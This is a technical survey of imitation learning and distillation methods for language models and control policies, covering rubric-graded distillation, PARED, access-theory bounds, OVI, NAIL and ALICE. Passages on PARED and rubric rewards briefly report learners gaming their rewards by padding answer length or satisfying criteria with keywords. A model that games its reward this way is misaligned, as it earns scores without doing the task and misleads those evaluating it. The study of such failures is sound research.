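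The rejected answers worked best when they came from the learner. Using another model's answers lowered the LMSYS score by about one point. Replacing the learner's first answers with newer ones during training also made the results worse. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. For the same reason, they do not recommend the method for very large learners, whose first answers may already be as good as the teacher's.

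### Asking the teacher to grade

An engineer who can keep querying the teacher can have it grade the learner's answers. In on-policy verbal distillation (OVD), the teacher grades each attempt in words that correspond to a fixed set of scores, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single grade with a rubric. For each prompt, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the learner's and writes 4 to 12 criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The teacher then checks each learner answer against every criterion, without seeing its own answers. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

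In one of the paper's examples, the learner must determine when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2,024. It never is, because the first three terms sum to $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. In one attempt, the learner factorised the expression correctly but did not complete the proof. In another, it invented a derivation and guessed 337. These attempts scored 0.77 and 0.23 under the rubric, but 0.70 and 0.55 under a single overall grade.

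Hong and colleagues compared the methods with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B as the learner, which answered without a long written chain of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
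|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 24.2 | 20.8 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 23.3 | 14.1 | 36.0 |
| OVD | 61.6 | 55.7 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| One overall grade | 62.5 | 56.6 | 38.8 | 36.3 |
| Rubric | 65.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 36.5 |
| Teacher | 80.8 | 67.1 | 57.5 | 78.7 |

GAD's success on chat prompts did not extend to these tests, whose answers a program can check. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could distinguish the two models so easily that its scores gave little information about which learner answer was better. A teacher that can solve the problem can also recognise a wrong solution, so its grades reward correctness as well as resemblance to the teacher's answers. Most of the gain came from having the teacher grade at all, since the rubric improved on a simple overall grade by only 2.5 points on AIME 2024.

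The large gains in mathematics overstate how much the learner acquired. The undistilled model already scored 70.4% on AIME 2024 with a long chain of reasoning, more than any distilled version scored without one. When Hong and colleagues allowed long reasoning after distillation, the rubric raised the score to 75.4% and GAD raised it to 70.7%. In the tests without long reasoning, none of the methods improved the science score by as much as one point.

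Rubrics can also train a better problem-solver than distillation does when the teacher's probabilities are available. Hong and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the teacher. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, cloning scored 17.3%, ordinary on-policy distillation 32.8% and rubrics 45.9%. On AIME problems, the teacher's log probability ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the rubric.

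The rubric method's AIME 2024 score fell from 65.0% to 47.1% when it used one teacher answer per prompt instead of four. Hong and colleagues estimate that teacher queries for a full training run cost about \$1,500. They also found that the learner satisfied the criteria with formatting or keywords instead of a correct solution in fewer than 2% of answers, mainly early in training.

### Demonstrations written by people

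When people write the demonstrations, there are no token probabilities to read, and the authors may not be available to grade anything. Cloning is the usual method. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL could learn more from a fixed set of texts. They rewrote IQ-Learn's objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[-\log\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

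The first term is the log loss of cloning, and the second is IQ-Learn's penalty on the rewards that the policy implies. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective reduces to cloning.

The method gave small improvements over cloning in summarising, translating and solving mathematical word problems, and its answers were more varied. It did not require the learner to generate text, so it added little training time. For the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189. GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from a cloned model in one family of models and was very difficult to stabilise in the other.

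Training on the learner's own text increased variety but hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a language model only adds tokens, so it cannot return to the text it had before a mistake, whereas a robot that leaves the road can learn to steer back. This largely removes one of GAIL's main advantages in control tasks, which is that the learner can practice recovering from its mistakes. GAD's improvements on chat prompts probably come more from reverse KL, which suits a learner too small to copy everything its teacher might write.

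PARED, a more recent method introduced by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learns a reward that people can inspect. It describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's answers. Its output $D$ is high for answers it classifies as demonstrations, and the reward is $\log D$.

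Despite the title, the demonstrations in the experiments came from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The method needs only text, so it would also work with text written by people, but the results do not show how well. The table gives the share of non-tied comparisons that a 3B Qwen learner won against its original version. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only judge and compared every pair in both orders.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
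|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Cloning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With plenty of demonstrations, PARED worked better as an addition to cloning than as a replacement. It is less clear whether the learned reward was necessary. After cloning, Wiliński and colleagues also trained the Qwen learner to maximise only the average helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and it won only 73.8% of comparisons. But a Gemma learner trained on these ratings alone won 75.9%, compared with 61.8% when trained with PARED.

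Because PARED uses a short list of features, Wiliński and colleagues could also trace how a learner exploited its reward. When they froze the classifier, the cloned Qwen learner's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, and its share of wins fell to 58.1%. The classifier's weights showed that it had learned to treat length as a sign of a demonstration. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table. When length was left out of the features, freezing the classifier made little difference. The learner won 83.7% of comparisons with the classifier frozen and 84.6% with it refitted.

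## What each kind of access to the expert is worth

Experiments that compare GAIL with cloning change several things at once, including the loss, the tuning and the learner's access to the environment. Recent theoretical work separates these effects by fixing what the learner can observe and analyzing how well any method could do with that information.

### One probability or the full distribution

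Liu and colleagues compare four kinds of access to a teacher whose policy the learner may be too small to copy. Either the learner (the online setting) or the teacher (the offline setting) generates the episodes. In each state of an episode, the learner receives either the teacher's full action distribution or only the teacher's probability for the action taken.

They measure error by the reverse KL between whole trajectories. Let $P^{\pi}$ be the distribution of trajectories under policy $\pi$. If the learner chooses $\hat\pi$ from a class $\Pi$ after $T$ episodes, the guarantees have the form

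$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi_E}) \le C_{\text{app}}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi},P^{\pi_E}) + C_{\text{est}}\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}.$$

The minimum is the error of the best policy in the class, which is zero if the teacher is realizable. $C_{\text{app}}$ limits the multiple of that error that the learner can end up with, and $C_{\text{est}}$ determines how many episodes the learner needs. The table gives the best possible values of both, ignoring constant factors.

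| Episodes from | Teacher reveals | $C_{\text{app}}$ | $C_{\text{est}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Full distribution | $B$ | $B$ |
| Teacher | Full distribution | $B$ | $B$ |
| Teacher | One probability | $B_\infty$ | $B_\infty$ |
| Learner | One probability | – | At least $B_\infty m/\log(em)$ |

$B$ limits how much rare trajectories with a very large mismatch add to the average error. $B_\infty$ comes from a stronger condition, that no policy in the class gives any trajectory more than $e^{B_\infty}$ times the teacher's probability. Both can grow with the horizon. $m$ is the smallest of the number of actions, the number of policies and $e^{B_\infty}$. Under the stronger condition, $B_\infty$ can replace $B$ throughout, so only a learner that sees one probability for each of its own actions is at a disadvantage.

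Suppose a state offers 100 actions. The teacher takes its favourite with probability 0.50 and each of the others with probability about 0.005, and the learner knows these probabilities but not which action is the favourite. If the learner sees recorded teacher actions with their probabilities, about half will be the favourite, identifiable by its 0.50, so it needs two recordings on average. If it instead tries its own actions and receives the teacher's probability for each, every wrong guess returns 0.005 and it needs about 50 tries. The full distribution would identify the favourite in one visit. A pretrained language model already predicts the likely tokens fairly well, so its search is probably much shorter than in this worst case.

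Even with the teacher's full action distributions, ordinary on-policy training can settle on the wrong policy. Suppose the teacher nearly always drives straight on at a junction. Candidate A does the same but would drive badly in the side street. Candidate B nearly always turns into the side street, where it drives exactly like the teacher. If training starts with B, most of the data come from the side street, so A looks worse even though it would hardly ever go there. In a formal version of this example, Liu and colleagues prove that choosing the policy with the lowest forward or reverse KL on the collected states can keep selecting B.

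They correct this by giving less weight to states the candidate would rarely reach and by capping each trajectory's total loss. Their algorithm has to score every policy in the class separately, and they leave a practical version to future work.

### Demonstrations without any probabilities

In all four settings, the teacher reveals at least one probability per action, which a recording of a human driver does not. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study recordings without any probabilities. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q})^2$, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap. Ignoring constants, their method guarantees

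$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi_E}) \lesssim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi_E}).$$

Neither term contains an explicit factor of the horizon. The method chooses the policy that holds up best against every rival $\pi'$ on the recorded trajectories $o_i$:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\!\left(\frac{P^{\pi}(o_i)}{P^{\pi'}(o_i)}\right), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}}.$$

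The unknown transition probabilities cancel in the ratio. If a policy gives a recording four times the rival's probability, $g$ is −0.33, and if it gives a quarter, $g$ is 0.33. If the policy gives a recording zero probability, $g$ is at most 1, while the log loss would be infinite. One odd recording therefore cannot rule out an otherwise good policy.

The rival policy works somewhat like GAIL's discriminator, but the method never runs the learner. The method is impractical for large policy classes because each candidate must be compared with every rival using products of many probabilities. If the expert's probabilities are available, the expert's own policy can replace the rival, and the problem becomes an ordinary minimisation.

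Combining the two papers suggests that hiding the expert's action probabilities need not increase the number of demonstrations an offline learner requires. Under Liu and colleagues' stronger condition, reverse KL is at most about $B_\infty$ times the squared Hellinger distance. They apply this conversion to a version of the estimator that uses the expert's probabilities, but it also applies to the version that does not. Demonstrations without probabilities therefore achieve the same bound up to constants, and in this theory the only benefit of having the probabilities is reduced computation.

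Ordinary cloning does less well when the learner is misspecified. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the cloned policy's squared distance from the expert can be about $H$ times that of the best policy in the class. With 1,000 steps, if the best policy has a squared distance of 0.0001, the cloned policy's could be about 0.1. Access to the expert's probabilities does not remove this factor, because they prove that any method that fits the policy one step at a time can lose a factor of order $H$ even when given the expert's entire policy. The proof uses a learner with separate parameters for every step and an exponentially small misspecification, so it does not show how large the loss is in typical problems.

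### When the learner cannot represent its expert

Zhang and colleagues, who treat a language model's whole response as one action, tested realizable and misspecified learners. For the realizable case, they improved a model with reinforcement learning and used it to teach the original model. After fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, the original model matched the teacher on Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, and on two sets of mathematics problems. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than fine-tuning.

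The results were much worse when the demonstrations came from outside the model's family. These demonstrations were correct solutions for Countdown and answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In both cases, the fine-tuned learner fell well short of its expert. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of misspecification, because a teacher trained from the learner's own starting point probably also produces text that is easier for the learner to copy.

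The theory identifies a problem that can arise even at horizon 1, where errors cannot compound. Suppose a teacher solves problems with a clever trick in 999 of 1,000 answers and by checking cases in the other one. Both methods are correct, but the learner is too small for the trick. Nearly all the recordings show it something it cannot do. Zhang and colleagues measure this mismatch by

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)},$$

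where $\pi_{\text{best}}$ is the best policy the learner can represent, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. In the example, $C$ is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, the expected loss after $N$ recorded answers is at least of the order of $\min\{1, C\log|\Pi|/N\}$, for every method that learns only from recordings. If $\log|\Pi|$ is 10, reducing the loss to 0.1 takes about 100,000 answers, compared with 100 when $C$ is 1.

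This limit should also apply to GAD and to inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed set of answers, because running the learner produces more text but no new information about the teacher. At horizon 1, requesting more sampled answers does not help either, because the learner has no influence on the prompt and each request just adds another recording. The teacher's probability for an answer the learner wrote does provide new information, and a grade from the teacher could too.

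On-policy distillation escapes the limit only if the teacher's probabilities point towards answers that are good for this learner. To state the condition, Zhang and colleagues split the training signal, here the teacher's log probability, into three parts:

$$\log\pi_E(y\mid x) = k(x) + u(x,y) + \alpha\, r(x,y).$$

Here $\alpha r$ follows the true reward, $u$ covers the teacher's other preferences (such as style), and $k$ depends only on the prompt. The condition is that a policy cannot get a nearly optimal training score by satisfying $u$ at the expense of the reward. If the learner's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and $u$ gives it an advantage of at most $\delta$, the learner's expected reward is within $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ of the best it could achieve.

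They illustrate the condition with a teacher that picks points scattered around (−2, 2), where a point earns a reward of 1 if its second coordinate is at least 0. One learner must keep the centre of its first coordinate at 0 but can move the second. It matches the teacher best at (0, 2) and succeeds 97.7% of the time. Another learner must use the same centre for both coordinates. Its best match is (0, 0), where it succeeds only half the time, because matching the teacher's first coordinate, which doesn't affect the reward, moves the centre of its second from 2 to 0. Forward KL would choose the same two centres, so changing the direction of the KL would not help.

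The choice of teacher also mattered in practice. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter learner, which scored 25.0% on two years of AIME problems before distillation. One teacher raised its score to 27.1% and the other, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, to 32.8%. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the theoretical gap, which was smaller for Skywork, as the condition predicts. The estimate required the true rewards, so an engineer who has only an expert to imitate cannot check the condition this way.

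On-policy training also requires a reasonable starting policy. The mismatch term in the finite-sample guarantee compares the best policy with the learner's starting policy rather than with the teacher. If the learner almost never checks cases at the start, it will seldom produce an answer that the teacher can approve.

### Sampled actions in the learner's own states

In longer tasks, the learner's actions affect the next state, so asking the expert for an action can reveal something that the recordings do not. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, train on the loss

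$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This is the log loss used in behavioral cloning, averaged over the states the learner visits. Estimating it requires only sampled actions from the expert, so the expert can be a person or a model that returns only text.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that a step that reduces reverse KL to a better teacher can make the learner worse. The table gives an example with three possible answers, which earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Both updates are natural-gradient steps of size 0.1, which are idealised updates that act directly on the policy's probabilities.

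| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.555 |
| Learner before the step | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| After a reverse-KL step | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.383 |
| After a log-loss step | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.422 |

The learner gives mediocre answers far more often than the teacher does, so reverse KL sharply lowers their probability, and much of that probability goes to bad answers. The log-loss step raises the probability of excellent answers by more than that of bad ones. If the learner can represent the teacher, the increase in bad answers under reverse KL is temporary, because further training still leads to the teacher's policy.

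A learner may not need to reproduce the expert's choices. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The total variation distance between their answer-length distributions was 30%, but their accuracy on AIME differed by only 5.5 percentage points. Viano and colleagues take advantage of such cases by learning the value of each action instead of the expert's policy.

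Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to the make of the car ahead. A cloned policy has to recognise every make to copy the driver, while a learner that knows the values only has to represent that both lanes are equally good. The gap in return is

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}Q^E(s_h,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}Q^E(s_h,a)\Big],$$

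where $Q^E(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then following the expert. The states in this formula come from the learner's runs, so the method has to ask the expert about them. The algorithm, called OVI, trains a separate policy for each step of the episode:

1. Run the policies for the earlier steps, and ask the expert for an action in each state they reach.
2. Start the policy for the current step with equal probabilities for all actions.
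3. Find the value function, among those the learner can represent, that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's.
4. Make actions with high values under that function more likely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, average the resulting policies and move on to the next step.

OVI uses neither the expert's probabilities nor the reward. If the learner's class of value functions, $\mathcal{Q}$, contains the expert's, the number of queries sufficient for a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ grows as $H^5R^4\log|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{Q}|/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where $R$ is the largest total reward and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. A variant reduces this to $H^3R^2\log|\mathcal{Q}|/\varepsilon^2$. These bounds grow steeply with the horizon $H$ but do not depend on the number of possible policies.

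Recordings alone cannot provide the same guarantee. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the learner has to consider only two value functions, one of them correct. Any offline method still needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ recordings, where $X$ is the number of states. With 1,000 states and a target gap of 0.1, that is about 10,000. The theorem does not cover a learner that combines recordings with its own runs, as GAIL does.

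Knowing the reward is not enough either. In another set of two-step tasks, the learner knows the exact reward and can both act and query the expert, but it again needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ episodes. The reward identifies the states worth reaching but not the actions that lead to them. So even if inverse reinforcement learning recovered the reward perfectly, the learner would still have to find out how the environment responds to its actions.

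Viano and colleagues trained learners with 2 to 64 units per layer to copy an expert network with two layers of 64 units in four simple control tasks. Each method received 10 expert trajectories or 10 rounds of expert answers. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the expert but got worse as it shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline value-based method, generally declined faster than OVI, so learning values helped less without queries. The experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps and did not include GAIL.

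### Experts that make random mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* offers another reason why interaction can help, even if the learner can represent the expert. The learner wants to match a clean expert $\pi_E$ but can observe only a noisy version,

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi_E + \eta\,\nu,$$

which follows the clean policy with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution $\nu$. In the worst case, noise multiplies the number of recordings an offline learner needs by about $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. With mistakes in 5% of steps, that factor is 187 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200.

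If the expert departs from its clean policy on 5% of steps, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no mistake. After a mistake leads away from the clean expert's path, the rest of the recording may show nothing useful about that path. A learner that can query the expert can stay on the path and ask again at each step, so the number of rounds it needs grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. These results assume that the learner knows the noise. A variant for deterministic experts removes this assumption if the noise is not too strong and does not favour any one wrong action.

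The experiments used language models. In one, a small transformer learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, either from a clean teacher or from one that made mistakes with probability 0.2 per token. Cloning was the fastest method with the clean teacher. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after a million interactions, while the paper's method, NAIL, reached perfect accuracy. This noise was especially harmful because every token after the teacher's first mistake was random.

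In NAIL, the learner generates practice text by always choosing its most probable token, whereas in standard on-policy distillation it samples. A learner that has closely copied a noisy teacher repeats the teacher's mistakes when it samples, and then has to practise on text that already contains them.

In the other experiment, a 1-billion-parameter teacher taught a 270-million-parameter learner to solve GSM8K problems. The teacher solved 60% at its normal sampling temperature, but raising the temperature to 4 made its answers so random that it solved none. Only the reverse-KL version of NAIL learned anything from this noisy teacher. With the teacher at its normal temperature, all the on-policy methods also beat cloning, but the learner was much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification could explain that result.

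Queries help here because the mistakes are random. If the expert makes the same mistake every time, asking again will only return it.

### What a simulator can replace

A simulator can sometimes make further queries to the expert unnecessary. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* distinguishes three regimes of *covariate shift*, the difference between the states in the training data and the states a policy reaches when it acts.

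| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Many recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | An expert that answers queries |

In the Goldilocks regime, the recordings contain the necessary corrections, but cloning gives them too little weight. The proposed remedy, ALICE, runs the learner in a simulator and, for each recorded state, estimates the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. It multiplies the loss in that state by this ratio, retrains the learner and repeats the process.

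Suppose the learner cannot reduce its error below 1% per step, an episode has 100 steps, and no state is more than 20 times as common for the learner as for the expert. The bound on the expected number of wrong actions is then 20 for cloning. For ALICE it is 1, if the learner can achieve a 1% error on the reweighted data and the estimated ratios are exact. Like GAIL, ALICE uses recordings of the expert and runs of the learner, but its simplest form needs no discriminator.

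Reweighting cannot help in the hard regime, because a state absent from the recordings contributes no loss to reweight. One version of ALICE matches the states that follow an action instead of the action itself, so the expert need not have visited every state, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's distribution of states in a single step. GAIL can also search for actions that lead back to the expert's states, so a queryable expert is necessary in the worst case, but not in every task with unfamiliar states.

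Rohatgi and colleagues guarantee only that learning from recordings gives a result close to the best policy in the class, so the hard regime does not contradict their guarantee. If no policy in the class can reliably get through an episode without a mistake, even the best match to the expert's trajectories is poor.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* could not show that ALICE beats cloning on standard benchmarks, because cloning already did well on them. With 25 expert trajectories, cloning scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah (the expert scored 4,487) and 3,258 on Hopper (the expert scored 3,554). The paper attributes earlier poor results for cloning to weak optimisation and unsuitable models. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on several of the same tasks, so GAIL's lead there provides little evidence about problems in the other two regimes.

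### Tests to run on a given problem

None of these papers tested a procedure for choosing a method. The checks below are inferences from their results.

A cloned policy is the natural starting point. An engineer can compare its log loss on held-out recordings with its performance when it acts. If the loss is low but the policy performs poorly, covariate shift is the likely cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* gives the example of a car that learns to brake whenever it was braking a moment earlier. This rule predicts the recorded actions well, but once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

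The log loss needs a baseline, because even a perfect copy of an expert that acts at random has a loss above zero. For the corridor expert, a perfect copy's loss averages 0.74 in the middle cell. An engineer who can read the expert's probabilities can calculate this minimum and subtract it. Otherwise, the loss of a much larger model trained on the same recordings can serve as a rough substitute.

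If nobody can score the learner's performance, a small batch of queries can reveal the shift, such as asking the expert for actions in 200 states from the learner's own runs. If the expert is deterministic and the learner disagrees with it in 20% of these states, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the rate clearly differs from a 1% rate on held-out recordings. For a stochastic expert, the learner's average log loss on the two sets of states is a better comparison.

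It is worth training a larger model on the same recordings to test for misspecification, even if that model is too slow to deploy. If it performs much better, the smaller learner probably cannot represent the expert, and on-policy queries become more attractive. The larger model could also serve as a substitute teacher, since its action probabilities are available and it can be queried any number of times. But it is trained only on the recordings, so it cannot remove the limit that Zhang and colleagues proved, and its outputs are unreliable in states unlike those recorded.

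An engineer can find out whether more demonstrations would help by training on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, doubling the data should in theory roughly halve the gap in return between the learner and the expert. If the expert is random, doubling may shrink the gap by only about 30%. If the gap stops shrinking, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the cause may be the learner's size, states missing from the recordings, or noise. Recordings that start from unusual states can test for missing states. Asking the expert about the same state several times shows how random its answers are, but not whether the variation is deliberate.

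The remaining choice depends on how long expert queries and environment steps take. DAgger's racing test used about 15,000 expert answers, which would take a person 12.5 hours at three seconds each. GAIL used 25 million steps on HalfCheetah. These would take 42 minutes in a simulator running 10,000 steps a second, but two weeks of nonstop operation on a physical robot making 20 decisions a second. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but an engineer who has measured these speeds can do the same calculation for any problem.

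A pilot can help an engineer decide whether to pay for an expert to stay available during training. The engineer could buy 1,000 corrections in states that the cloned policy reaches and 1,000 more steps of ordinary demonstrations, then train one copy of the learner on each. If the corrections help no more than the demonstrations, the engineer has little reason to pay for that availability.
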